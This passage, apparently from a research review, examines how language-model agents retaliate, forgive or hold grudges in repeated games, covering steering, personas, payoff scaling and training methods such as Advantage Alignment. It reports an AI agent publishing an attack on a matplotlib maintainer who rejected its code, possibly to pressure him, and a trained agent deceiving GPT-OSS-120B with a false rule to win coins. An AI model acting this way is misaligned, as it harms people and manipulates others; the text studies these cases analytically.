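These words are limited evidence of a wish to punish, because with 20 candidates at every position in a long text, a word has many chances to appear. We also can't tell from the words who would be punishing whom. In that same game, the model wrote that its partner was trying to punish it, which is closer to fear of punishment than to a wish to inflict it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues divided each round's reasoning into 40 stretches and found punishment words in 70% of them against tit-for-tat and in 56% against a constant defector, which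 can't punish because it ignores what the model does. That difference supports the fear reading, but the words also appeared in 59% of stretches against a partner that always cooperated, where there was no punishment to fear or inflict.

Finding a word inside the network also does not show that it influenced the move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test whether removing these concepts would make the model retaliate less, though they suggest this as a next step.

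### Steering forgiveness and anger

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) intervened directly on a model's internal state. They prompted Qwen 2.5-7B to respond to moral dilemmas in forgiving and unforgiving ways, and took the average difference in activity at layer 20 of 28 as a direction representing forgiveness. They then added a multiple of this direction to the model's activity while it played eight short scenarios, including a trust game after a betrayal and a prisoner's dilemma with a history.

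Steering the model towards forgiveness made its language more forgiving in every game, according to ratings by GPT-4.1-mini. But in the trust game, the costly punishment game and the partner-choice game, stronger steering made its choices less forgiving. With strong steering in the trust game, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent the other player a cautious $30 or so. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and dwell on what it might gain by investing.

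The direction that Sun and Zhang found seems to control talk about forgiveness more than the act of forgiving. This is a reason not to judge forgiveness from what a model writes, and it shows how hard it is to find the internal cause of a disposition. Their scenarios were single decisions with the past described in the prompt, so the results don't show whether a steered agent would return to cooperation in live play.

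Sun and Zhang built a separate direction for whether the model expects other players to forgive. Adding it changed the model's predictions about others more than adding the forgiveness direction did, so the two are at least partly distinct inside the network. A tester could use this direction to run the test in the last row of the table of predictions, raising the model's expectation that its partner will cooperate while leaving the recorded defection in place. The retaliation would look like a disposition if it continued, and like a calculation based on the model's expectations if it stopped.

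Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, similarly steered models with anger and five other emotions. They derived a direction for each emotion from people's descriptions of emotional events and added it to the middle third of a model's layers. The models made decisions in scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game, the ultimatum game and several other games. Steering changed the decisions, but the changes were often unstable and varied between models, and some were the opposite of what people do when they feel the same emotion.

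It is also uncertain how well the anger direction captures anger. Lin and colleagues checked it by steering one layer at a time and asking the model to name its own emotional state. "Anger" ranked above the other answers in 20 of 88 layers at the weakest setting, in 14 at eight times that strength, and in 29 at eighty times that strength. If the direction captured anger well, the count should have risen steadily with steering strength, as it very nearly did for sadness.

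Their two main measures are how much an emotion changes a model's decisions and whether it changes them in the direction seen in people. Neither is specific to retaliation. To show that anger makes a model retaliate, a tester would have to steer the model toward anger both after a round of mutual cooperation and after a round in which its partner exploited it. If anger reduced cooperation equally in both cases, the steering would have made the model more hostile in general, without specifically changing how it responds to defection.

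## Testing whether the behaviour carries over to new settings

An agent that retaliates in one game under one prompt may behave differently in another game or under another prompt. The smallest change a tester can make is to alter the numbers and labels in the same game. Larger changes include using a different prompt language, persona, game, partner or model version. The largest is moving the agent to open-ended work with people.

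Most studies of such changes report how often a model cooperates overall, which is a poor measure of retaliation. A model that cooperates in half its rounds may be copying a partner who defects half the time, or it may be choosing at random. To tell these apart, the tester has to compare how often the model cooperates after the partner cooperates and after the partner defects.

### The same game in different units

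Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the prisoner's dilemma unchanged, because the common factor cancels out of thresholds such as grim trigger's (T−R)/(T−P). *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models treat the rescaled games alike. Each of five models played ten-round games against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each player to minimise its total penalty. Mutual cooperation gave each player a penalty of 2 and mutual defection a penalty of 6, while a lone defector got 0 and its partner 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran 10,000 games across five languages and four pairings of personas.

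Every model's cooperation rate varied with the factor. The rate ranged from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20, 44% to 68% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 68% to 87% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 40% to 49% for Qwen3 235B and 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rates often moved in opposite directions, so their average varied by only 15 percentage points.

These are overall cooperation rates, but Han and colleagues also measured how the models responded to the previous round. Let p_CD be the chance that a model cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, and likewise for the other three outcomes. Then

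reciprocity = ½[(p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD)]

persistence = ½[(p_CC + p_CD) − (p_DC + p_DD)].

Reciprocity measures how much the partner's last move affects the model's next move, and persistence measures how much the model's own last move affects it. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. Grim trigger scores ½ on both. Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models, though only modestly in Claude. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in Qwen, which cooperated more after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated.

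A highly persistent agent tends to repeat its last move whatever its partner does. This can look like a grudge when the agent keeps defecting after its partner returns to cooperation, but such an agent also keeps cooperating after its partner defects. Some of the persistence may come from pooling games with different personas. If one persona makes a model cooperate throughout and another makes it defect throughout, the model's last move will predict its next one in the pooled games even though it never reacts to its partner.

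### Prompts in other languages

The payoff factor affected cooperation more in some languages than in others. Within each model, the gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates was about twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive. English was the most sensitive language for four of the five models. No language made all the models more cooperative.

We can't attribute all of this to language, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the numbers as penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues kept this error to match the prompts in earlier work, and they treat the five versions as different prompts.

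Several of the same researchers had earlier tried to identify the models' strategies in each language. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), they trained a neural network on simulated games to recognise four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. They applied the network to ten-round games played by four language models and kept only the labels it gave with more than 90% confidence. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for GPT-4o, at 34%, and for Llama 3.1 405B, at 46.5%.

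Such labels can't identify a grudge because grim trigger is not one of the four rules. Pal and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed grim trigger, which can produce the same moves as win-stay, lose-shift, so some of the GPT-4o games labelled win-stay, lose-shift may belong under grim trigger instead. Huynh and colleagues also counted a game under every rule that fitted it, so a game of unbroken cooperation counted under three of the four.

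Their language results are unusable as they stand, because the main text reports the most unconditional defection in Arabic and the appendix reports it in English. The paper is also inconsistent about Llama, which mostly plays win-stay, lose-shift according to the results section but often defects unconditionally according to the conclusion. The later study by Han and colleagues gives another reason for caution about this method, since 95% of its tit-for-tat labels and 97% of its win-stay, lose-shift labels went to games that fitted none of the four rules exactly.

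### Personas that work backwards

Han and colleagues gave each player a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table shows how many percentage points more often each model cooperated with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one.

| Model | Penalties multiplied by 0.01 or 0.1 | Penalties multiplied by 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
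| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

With the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at the larger penalties too.

The models may sometimes have mistaken the penalties for rewards, which would fit the direction of these results. For a player that wants high numbers, option B, the cooperative move, gives 10 instead of 6 if the partner chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 if the partner chooses B. A selfish player that misreads the game this way will always choose B, and the researchers will count it as a cooperator. A cooperative player that misreads it will choose A, because both players get 6 if they both choose A, but only 2 if they both choose B. Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku made this mistake when it played in Vietnamese with penalties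 multiplied by 0.1.

Some indirect support comes from a public goods game in the same earlier study, where the numbers represented gains. With the selfish persona, none of the three models contributed more than about 2% of the time, as expected. That game used different models, though, so the comparison is only suggestive. Han and colleagues confirmed that the recorded payoffs matched the moves, but this doesn't show that the models understood the payoffs. Asking each model which outcome was best for it, as Fontana and colleagues did in their games, would help to show whether they did.

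The misreading could change overall cooperation rates, but it would not affect the reciprocity measure. If both players swap the meanings of the two options, a player that matches its partner's last move still matches it.

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote longer personas and gave them to four small open models. The 20 personas were short biographies, including one of a man with a harsh upbringing who retaliates if betrayed. The models played against GPT-4.1 mini. In each of 15 rounds, both players said something in European Portuguese and then chose to split or steal, with the usual payoffs.

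Across 160 games, both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B cooperated throughout most of their games, while the two Gemma models varied more. The vengeful man belonged to a group of emotionally reactive personas, which was among the three most cooperative of the five groups. This doesn't show that the persona failed, because a vengeful character has little to avenge when its partner mostly cooperates, and the researchers had not scripted the partner to betray anyone. Leon and colleagues define a retaliation rate, but their discussion covers only outcomes and broader strategy labels.

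One of those labels is grim trigger, and the rule for assigning it is too loose. A game qualifies if the model cooperated in the first round and, after some defection by the partner, defected in every remaining round. If the partner defects in the last round, no rounds remain, so a game that began with the model cooperating qualifies even if the model defected only once, early on.

Agents talked of vengeance more often when both players stole or when the partner had exploited them, and less often when they exploited the partner. This pattern fits retaliation better than greed. But Sun and Zhang's steering results showed that what an agent says is weak evidence about its moves.

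### The same dilemma with a moral story

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) placed the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game in business settings. In one, two partners contract to report and pool their earnings honestly, and each can cheat by under-reporting. In another, two companies decide whether to train their AI products on data that violates users' privacy. The third is about polluting production. A neutral version had no moral story. Nine models each played against a partner who always cooperated and one who always defected, with and without a threat of elimination for low earnings.

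All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 34% to 56%, and Qwen3-235B's from 0% to 8%. These rates measure cooperation in the public goods game as the share of its money that a model contributed.

Backmann and colleagues also report how closely each model copied its partner's previous move. Because half the games were against constant cooperators and half against constant defectors, the two averages are enough to estimate how each model treated each kind of partner. If m is the average cooperation rate and o the average copying rate, the model cooperated with cooperators at a rate of about m + o − ½ and with defectors at about m − o + ½. (These are approximations, since the copying rate leaves out the first round.)

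| Model | With a constant cooperator: neutral → moral | With a constant defector: neutral → moral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% → 76% | 6% → 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% → 79% | 39% → 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% → 82% | 8% → 30% |
| o3-mini | 38% → 53% | 2% → 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% → 43% | 3% → 18% |

The moral story made the models kinder to cooperators, but it also made GPT-4o defect less often against the constant defector, from about 94% of the time in the neutral version to about 40% in the moral ones. Claude kept more of its distinction between the two kinds of player, treating cooperators about 52 points better than defectors in both versions.

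GPT-4o's partner never returned to cooperation, so GPT-4o's restraint wasn't forgiveness. The restraint also lost GPT-4o money, but it may still be morally right, since violating users' privacy harms people outside the game whether or not a competitor does it too. Testing for grudges would require a partner who cheats on the contract for one month and then reports honestly.

### New games and new partners

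The broadest comparison so far is Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. It covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, including auctions, bargaining, trust games and four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. All the models played against scripted partners, including 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma. Sixteen models, most of them small, also played one another, five times in each game. The other nine, which were larger, played only against the scripts, once in each game.

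The models performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic reasoning. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of 6% of the mean. They differed much more in the ten cooperation games, where cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A model's cooperativeness carried over to some games better than to others. GPT-5 Nano also trusted least in the trust games, and the Claude models trusted a good deal. But Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated only 20% of the time, scored 0.59 for trust, slightly above the Claude average of 0.57. In bargaining, the models that cooperated more did not demand less. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral carried its cooperation over to three new games. We can't tell from any of these comparisons whether retaliation carries over from one game to another. Affonso measures retaliation,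 but only as an average over all ten cooperation games. The table gives some of the rates.

| Model | Cooperates overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
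| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |

None of the 25 models cooperated more than about 24% of the time after a defection. After cooperation, their cooperation rates ranged from 2% to 93%. Defecting after a defection therefore carries over to nearly every model, but it counts as retaliation only if the model would otherwise have cooperated, which GPT-5 Nano would not have done.

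Overall cooperation also depends on the company a model keeps. Opus 4.6 met only scripted partners, who cooperated in 72% of the rounds it responded to. Haiku 4.5 also played the other small models, and its partners cooperated in only 50%. If Opus had met Haiku's mix of moves and responded to them as before, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time, compared with 37% for Haiku. The gap of 32 points shrinks to 12. (Some of the difference in partners is the models' own doing, because a script such as tit-for-tat cooperates more with a cooperative player.)

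Most of the small models cooperated about as much, or more, with copies of themselves as with others. The drop with strangers was smaller than for the re-matched pricing algorithms, whose high prices almost disappeared.

Llama 3.3's results are the clearest reason not to assume that behaviour carries over. It always cooperated after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' first experiment and in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's study, it cooperated 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and more often after its partner defected. The games, temperature and prompts all differed. An example in Affonso's supplement suggests that the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next. If so, a model could easily have misread the record of past moves.

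### Are the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders?

Affonso calls three Gemini models grudge-holders because they usually cooperated after their partner cooperated, but less than 3% of the time after the partner defected. He compares them to grim trigger, but his definition, like Singh and colleagues' measure of forgiveness, doesn't distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat.

The cut-off puts some very similar models in different categories. Gemini 3 Pro counts as a grudge-holder and Claude Opus 4.6 as a strict reciprocator, but the difference between them could easily be chance, since Gemini cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections and Claude cooperated after about 8 of 179.

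The round-by-round figures are more useful. If a model played grim trigger in every game, its cooperation rate could never rise from one round to the next. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 55.7% in round 3 to 65.6% in round 5, so in at least six of its 61 games it switched from defecting to cooperating, which grim trigger doesn't allow. Opus 4.6's rate rose from 70.8% in round 2 to 79.2% in round 5, so it also returned to cooperation in some games. The figures pool several kinds of game, and they don't show whether the partner had gone back to cooperating first. Affonso has published the moves, so anyone could check how each model treats a partner who defected earlier but now cooperates.

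The prompts gave the number of rounds, and the models differed in how they played the last one. Cooperation fell from 54% in round 9 to 0% in round 10 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47% to 1.5% for GPT-4.1, but stayed at 57% for Opus 4.6. Gemini and GPT-4.1 seem to cooperate partly because their partner can still respond, which looks more like calculation than a fixed rule.

### New versions of the same model

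Replacing an agent's model with its successor can change the agent's behaviour as much as switching to a competitor's model. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 57% in Gemini 3.

Most of this change was in how the models treated cooperators. After a partner cooperated, the cooperation rate fell from 67% in GPT-4o mini to 10.5% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 12.5% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 84% in Gemini 3 Flash. After a defection, both newer models cooperated less than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Flash therefore retaliates in a way that 2.0 Flash did not, because it usually cooperates with cooperators and can withdraw that cooperation when a partner defects.

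Defection rose from about 50% with GPT-4o mini to 94% with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company upgrading from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The figure of 33 comes from comparing the cooperation rates of GPT-4o mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

He also calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but cooperation rates among OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 54%. That range is about twice the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic averages, which are 28% and 55%. The decline at OpenAI also doesn't extend to every later model, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. The announced ending may have affected the small GPT-5 models most, if they reasoned backward from the last round. Repeating the games with an uncertain ending would show how much of the decline remains.

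### The agent whose code was refused

In February 2026, an AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. After the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published an attack on him and later apologised. Shambaugh wrote several posts about the episode, and the agent's operator eventually came forward.

The sequence resembles retaliation, but at least four explanations fit it. The agent may have had a trained tendency to retaliate, been playing a combative character described in its instructions, or been trying to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Or a person may have directed the attack. The apology doesn't show which explanation is right, because the agent could have apologised because someone told it to, because the attack had failed, or because apologies usually follow criticism in the text it learned from.

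Even if an agent's personality text told it to stand its ground, that would not prove that the text caused an attack. In Han and colleagues' games, telling a model to be selfish often had the opposite effect, and some of Leon and colleagues' models cooperated almost regardless of their persona. To find out what the text contributed, a tester would have to run the same agent many times with and without the text.

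A refusal also differs from a defection in the prisoner's dilemma. A maintainer who turns down code may be applying the project's rules, and the agent may not have lost anything it was entitled to. Calling the agent's response retaliation assumes that it treated the refusal as a wrong.

One case like this can show that an agent in ordinary use can publish an attack after a refusal, but not how often agents do so or which of the four explanations is right. To find out, a tester could give copies of an agent the same coding task in a private test project, with a scripted maintainer who accepts the code, refuses it politely or refuses it with an insult. The accepted submissions are a necessary control, because an agent that also attacks maintainers who accept its code isn't retaliating.

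The tester would then change one thing at a time. If the attacks stop when the tester removes the personality text, role-play is the likely cause. If they stop when the agent learns that the refusal is final, the agent was probably attacking to get the code accepted. If they continue in both conditions and no human is sending messages, that would suggest a trained tendency. Finally, to test for a grudge, the tester would have the maintainer accept the code and check whether the agent keeps attacking.

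## Training an agent to retaliate without holding a grudge

A well-trained agent should meet three conditions. No partner should be able to exploit it for long, it should return to cooperation when its partner does, and two copies of it should recover if one defects by accident. Forgiveness helps a pair recover from an accident, but it also reduces the penalty for deliberate defection. Generous tit-for-tat still meets all three conditions with the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, as long as it forgives no more than about 26% of defections. Plain tit-for-tat meets only the first two.

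Telling a model that partners make mistakes, or editing its record of past rounds, can make it more cooperative without training, but only while someone controls the prompt. The methods below change the agent itself or the rules of the game.

### Why the obvious rewards fail

The simplest training method rewards each agent for its own points. Q-learners trained this way often end up defecting, and so do language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by having copies play each other. After each batch of games, the training made a model more likely to repeat moves that had earned it an above-average total. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the payoff for constant defection and gradually fell to it. Neither this training nor the Q-learners'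 accounts for what the partner learns from a defection.

Rewarding both agents for their combined points removes the incentive to defect, but also any reason to retaliate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the combined total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating instead of defecting therefore adds 1 point to the total if the partner cooperates and 3 points if the partner defects, so the reward favours cooperation most strongly when the agent should retaliate. Retaliation could still raise the total by teaching a defector to cooperate, but a training partner with the same combined reward soon learns to cooperate without it.

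### How opponent shaping works

Opponent shaping trains an agent to account for how its actions change what the other agent does or learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with an algorithm called LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness").

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable parameters of the agent and its partner, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected totals. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. LOLA assumes that the partner is about to take a learning step of its own, from θ₂ to θ₂ + η∇₂V₂, where η is the size of the step. The agent then tries to raise the total it will earn after that step. The partner's step depends on θ₁, because the agent's behaviour determines which changes would benefit the partner. By the chain rule, the agent's gradient is

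∇₁V₁ + η(∇₁∇₂V₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁,

with the derivatives of V₁ taken at the partner's new parameters. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures which changes in the partner would help the agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent can alter the partner's learning step. If the agent answers defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation, the partner's next step goes towards cooperation, and the second term gives the agent credit for that.

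LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But Piche and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that square is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to get a similar effect. Their method uses advantages. The advantage of a move is how much better it turned out for a player than that player's average from the same situation. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment replaces that with

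A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ(Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ)A²ₜ.

A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the current round, and the sum is over the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds k, with recent rounds counting for more. The discount factor is γ, and β sets the strength of the extra term.

The formula comes from assuming that the partner chooses a move more often when that move has more value to it. A move's value to the partner depends partly on how the agent treats the partner afterwards, so the agent gains by treating the partner well after moves that helped the agent and badly after moves that hurt the agent. This gives four cases.

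| How the agent has done recently | A move that helps the partner becomes | A move that hurts the partner becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and a partner's defection in round 6 leaves the agent 3 points below what it expected. In round 7 the sum is 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7, so the extra term is the partner's advantage times 0.5 × 0.9 × (−2.7), or about −1.2. If the agent then defects and leaves the partner 3 points below its average, the extra term adds about 3.6 to the credit for defecting.

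Now suppose the partner cooperates in round 7 while the agent retaliates, which leaves the agent 3 points better off than expected. In round 8 the sum is 0.81 × (−3) + 0.9 × 3 = 0.27, which is positive, so the extra term favours helping the partner again. If the partner had defected again in round 7, the sum would have stayed negative. The formula therefore encourages forgiveness as well as retaliation, though only weakly right after the partner resumes cooperating. These sums are used only during training, and the finished agent follows the responses it has learned.

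Duque and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks that could see the whole history of a 16-round game. Over ten training runs, the networks' probabilities of cooperating after each outcome closely resembled those of tit-for-tat. Ordinary reinforcement learners tend to learn to always defect in this game, so the extra term appears to have produced this behavior. But an agent that learns strict tit-for-tat still fails the third condition.

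Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term is zero whenever the two agents are already at a Nash equilibrium. This means training won't disrupt a good equilibrium. But mutual defection is an equilibrium too, so the method doesn't help a pair that has already reached it.

### Advantage Alignment on a language model

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on three ten-round games. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. They labelled the moves A and B and did not mention the game's name.

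In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players see all the values. Each player claims a quantity of each item, and if the claims exceed the supply, the players share the items in proportion to their claims. Players cooperate by leaving an item to the player who values it more.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, uses ten coins. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages before claiming coins. If both claim all ten, each gets five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 per player. If the player with the winning hand takes all ten, the average is 50.

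The researchers made two changes to suit language models. In half the games, the agent trained with an earlier version of itself instead of the current one. And to judge whether an agent had done better than average, they compared games that started from the same random seed, so that luck didn't obscure differences in play.

The table shows what each kind of agent earned per round in the two splitting games, averaged over eight training runs. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents were trained each on its own reward, and the cooperators were trained on the combined reward. In Split No-Comm, both were simple scripts. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is what the partner earned.

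| Game and agent | With its own kind | With a cooperator | With a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm: Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 134.0 / 102.7 | 82.0 / 86.5 |
| Split No-Comm: cooperator | About 128 | About 128 | 68.3 / 141.7 |
| Split No-Comm: greedy | 82.5 | 141.7 / 68.3 | 82.5 |
| Trust-and-Split: Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 / 37.1 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Trust-and-Split: cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
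| Trust-and-Split: greedy | 27.5 | 50.6 / 17.5 | 27.5 |

Agents trained on the combined reward cooperated nearly perfectly with each other, but against greedy agents they did worse than greedy agents did against each other. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment mostly avoided this. They also made greed less profitable than cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy partner earned 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent, while a cooperator earned 37.1 and a copy of that agent earned 41.6.

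In the prisoner's dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with opponents that always cooperated. Against an opponent that always defected, they lost only the first round. Over ten rounds, that averages 0.9 points a round for the agent and 1.4 for the defector.

Advantage Alignment agents also appear to exploit cooperators in the table, partly because two of the eight training runs in each splitting game failed and ended in greedy play. If the agents from those runs treated cooperators as other greedy agents do, the remaining six in Trust-and-Split earned about 43 to the cooperators' 44, which isn't exploitation. The same correction in Split No-Comm leaves a gap of about 131 to 114, so the successful agents there probably did exploit partners who never retaliated. The method doesn't discourage this, since each agent still tries to maximise its own total.

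Piche and colleagues also ran a stronger test of exploitability. They froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent to maximize only its own reward against it in Trust-and-Split. Across all eight runs, the new agent ended up cooperating. A new agent trained the same way against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, was exploiting it after about 50 training steps. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

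There is much less evidence on recovery after a single defection. Piche and colleagues give one example from each game in which the agent retaliated and then returned to cooperation. It retaliated for one round in the prisoner's dilemma example and for two in the Split No-Comm example. They don't report how often the agent recovers or how long it usually takes. The high scores between copies don't show how reliably it recovers either, because copies that seldom defect rarely need to forgive each other.

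The method needs the partner's rewards as well as the agent's, but only during training. One run took between 6 and 48 hours on a single H100, a high-end data-centre processor. The results also depend on the model. Three attempts to train Olmo 3 7B with the settings used for Qwen all failed, and its answers became malformed after about 400 steps. Malformed answers are easy to spot. The greedy runs are also easy to spot if the tester looks at each run separately, because their average reward stays at the level of constant defection.

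Choosing β also takes care. If it is too small, the agents become greedy, and if it is too large, they can gain credit by doing badly themselves, because a negative sum multiplied by the partner's negative advantage is positive. Training then rewards a pair for harming each other, which it was meant to prevent.

Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat takes much less compute than training one. Piche and colleagues found that this worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where it is less obvious what counts as a defection.

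### Training on stated values

Another approach is to write down the values an agent should have and train it on those. In 2024, Tennant and colleagues trained a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in this way. They used utilitarian rewards, which depend on the consequences of a move, and deontological rewards, which depend on whether the move obeys a moral rule.

A utilitarian reward equal to both players' total points has the flaw already described, because it never favours retaliation. A moral rule against defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round is more selective. It forbids a grudge against a partner who has returned to cooperation, but leaves the agent free to retaliate against one who has just defected. With the usual payoffs, an agent gains at most 2 points in a round by breaking the rule, so a penalty above 2 outweighs the immediate temptation. The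 agent's own points still give it a reason to defect after its partner defects. The agent will probably learn tit-for-tat, which cannot recover from an accidental defection.

*MoralReason* (2025) reports that the model Tennant and colleagues trained also applied its moral framework in similar games. But it argues that this can't establish real generalisation, because the training was so long and the test games were so close to the training game. In a tougher test, *Pedagogical Games* found that training a model on moral rewards in purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only with repeated public goods games, and training on two-player games of reciprocity did not carry over. That is discouraging for teaching an agent forgiveness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then using it elsewhere, though fewer harmful actions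 aren't the same as less grudge-holding.

Backmann and colleagues point to another risk from earlier work on moral alignment, which found that ethical constraints can make models more cooperative but also easier for selfish agents to exploit. A test with only cooperative partners won't reveal this weakness, which appears when the moral agent keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, instead used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. They defined two sets of preferences, worked out the best strategy under each in simple games, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the solutions and the reasoning behind them. The *homo economicus* version was trained to maximize only its own payoff, while the *homo moralis* version also gives weight to what would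 happen if everyone acted as it does. The method used a small training set and didn't need human ratings or reinforcement learning.

One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A strategy for this game includes a reply to defection, so the examples can teach retaliation. But the game ends after that reply, and the agent never has to decide whether to return to cooperation.

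A repeated game alone wouldn't teach *homo moralis* to forgive. If no one makes a mistake, two grim-trigger players earn 3 points a round for ever, as do two generous tit-for-tat players, so asking what would happen if everyone used the same rule gives no reason to prefer either. Once accidental defections are possible, the grim pair eventually falls to about 1 point a round, and generous tit-for-tat is clearly the better rule for everyone to use. Anyone who uses this method to teach forgiveness should therefore include accidental defections in the games they solve.

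Lu and colleagues also had the fine-tuned agents set prices in a repeated market with two sellers. Under a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, unmodified GPT-4o set prices close to the monopoly level, the self-interested version set lower prices, and the moral version set the lowest, though still above the competitive level. Under a prompt that stressed competition, the moral version priced well below the competitive level. Its prices changed least between the two prompts, but they still depended on the wording. These price levels don't show whether the agents would punish a price cut, or for how long.

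### Changing the rules instead of the agent

Designers can also change the agent's setting instead of the agent itself. For example, agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can share information about one another. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a donation game. In each round, one agent decides whether to give up an amount c so that another agent receives a larger amount b. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay or punish a donor directly. After each decision, the recipient posts a public message about the donor, whose tone can range from praise to harsh criticism.

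With an indefinite number of rounds and no gossip, six of the eight language models tested never donated. With gossip, average cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode. Some models varied widely between runs. Qwen3-235B averaged 69% over five runs with a standard error of 24 points, so it must have cooperated almost fully in some runs and hardly at all in others.

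Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always defected and never posted messages. The more times it defected, the less the others helped it. In another test, two defectors praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else, but with most models the honest agents still earned more. Gossip did little when the agents knew the number of rounds in advance, because most reasoning models then refused to donate.

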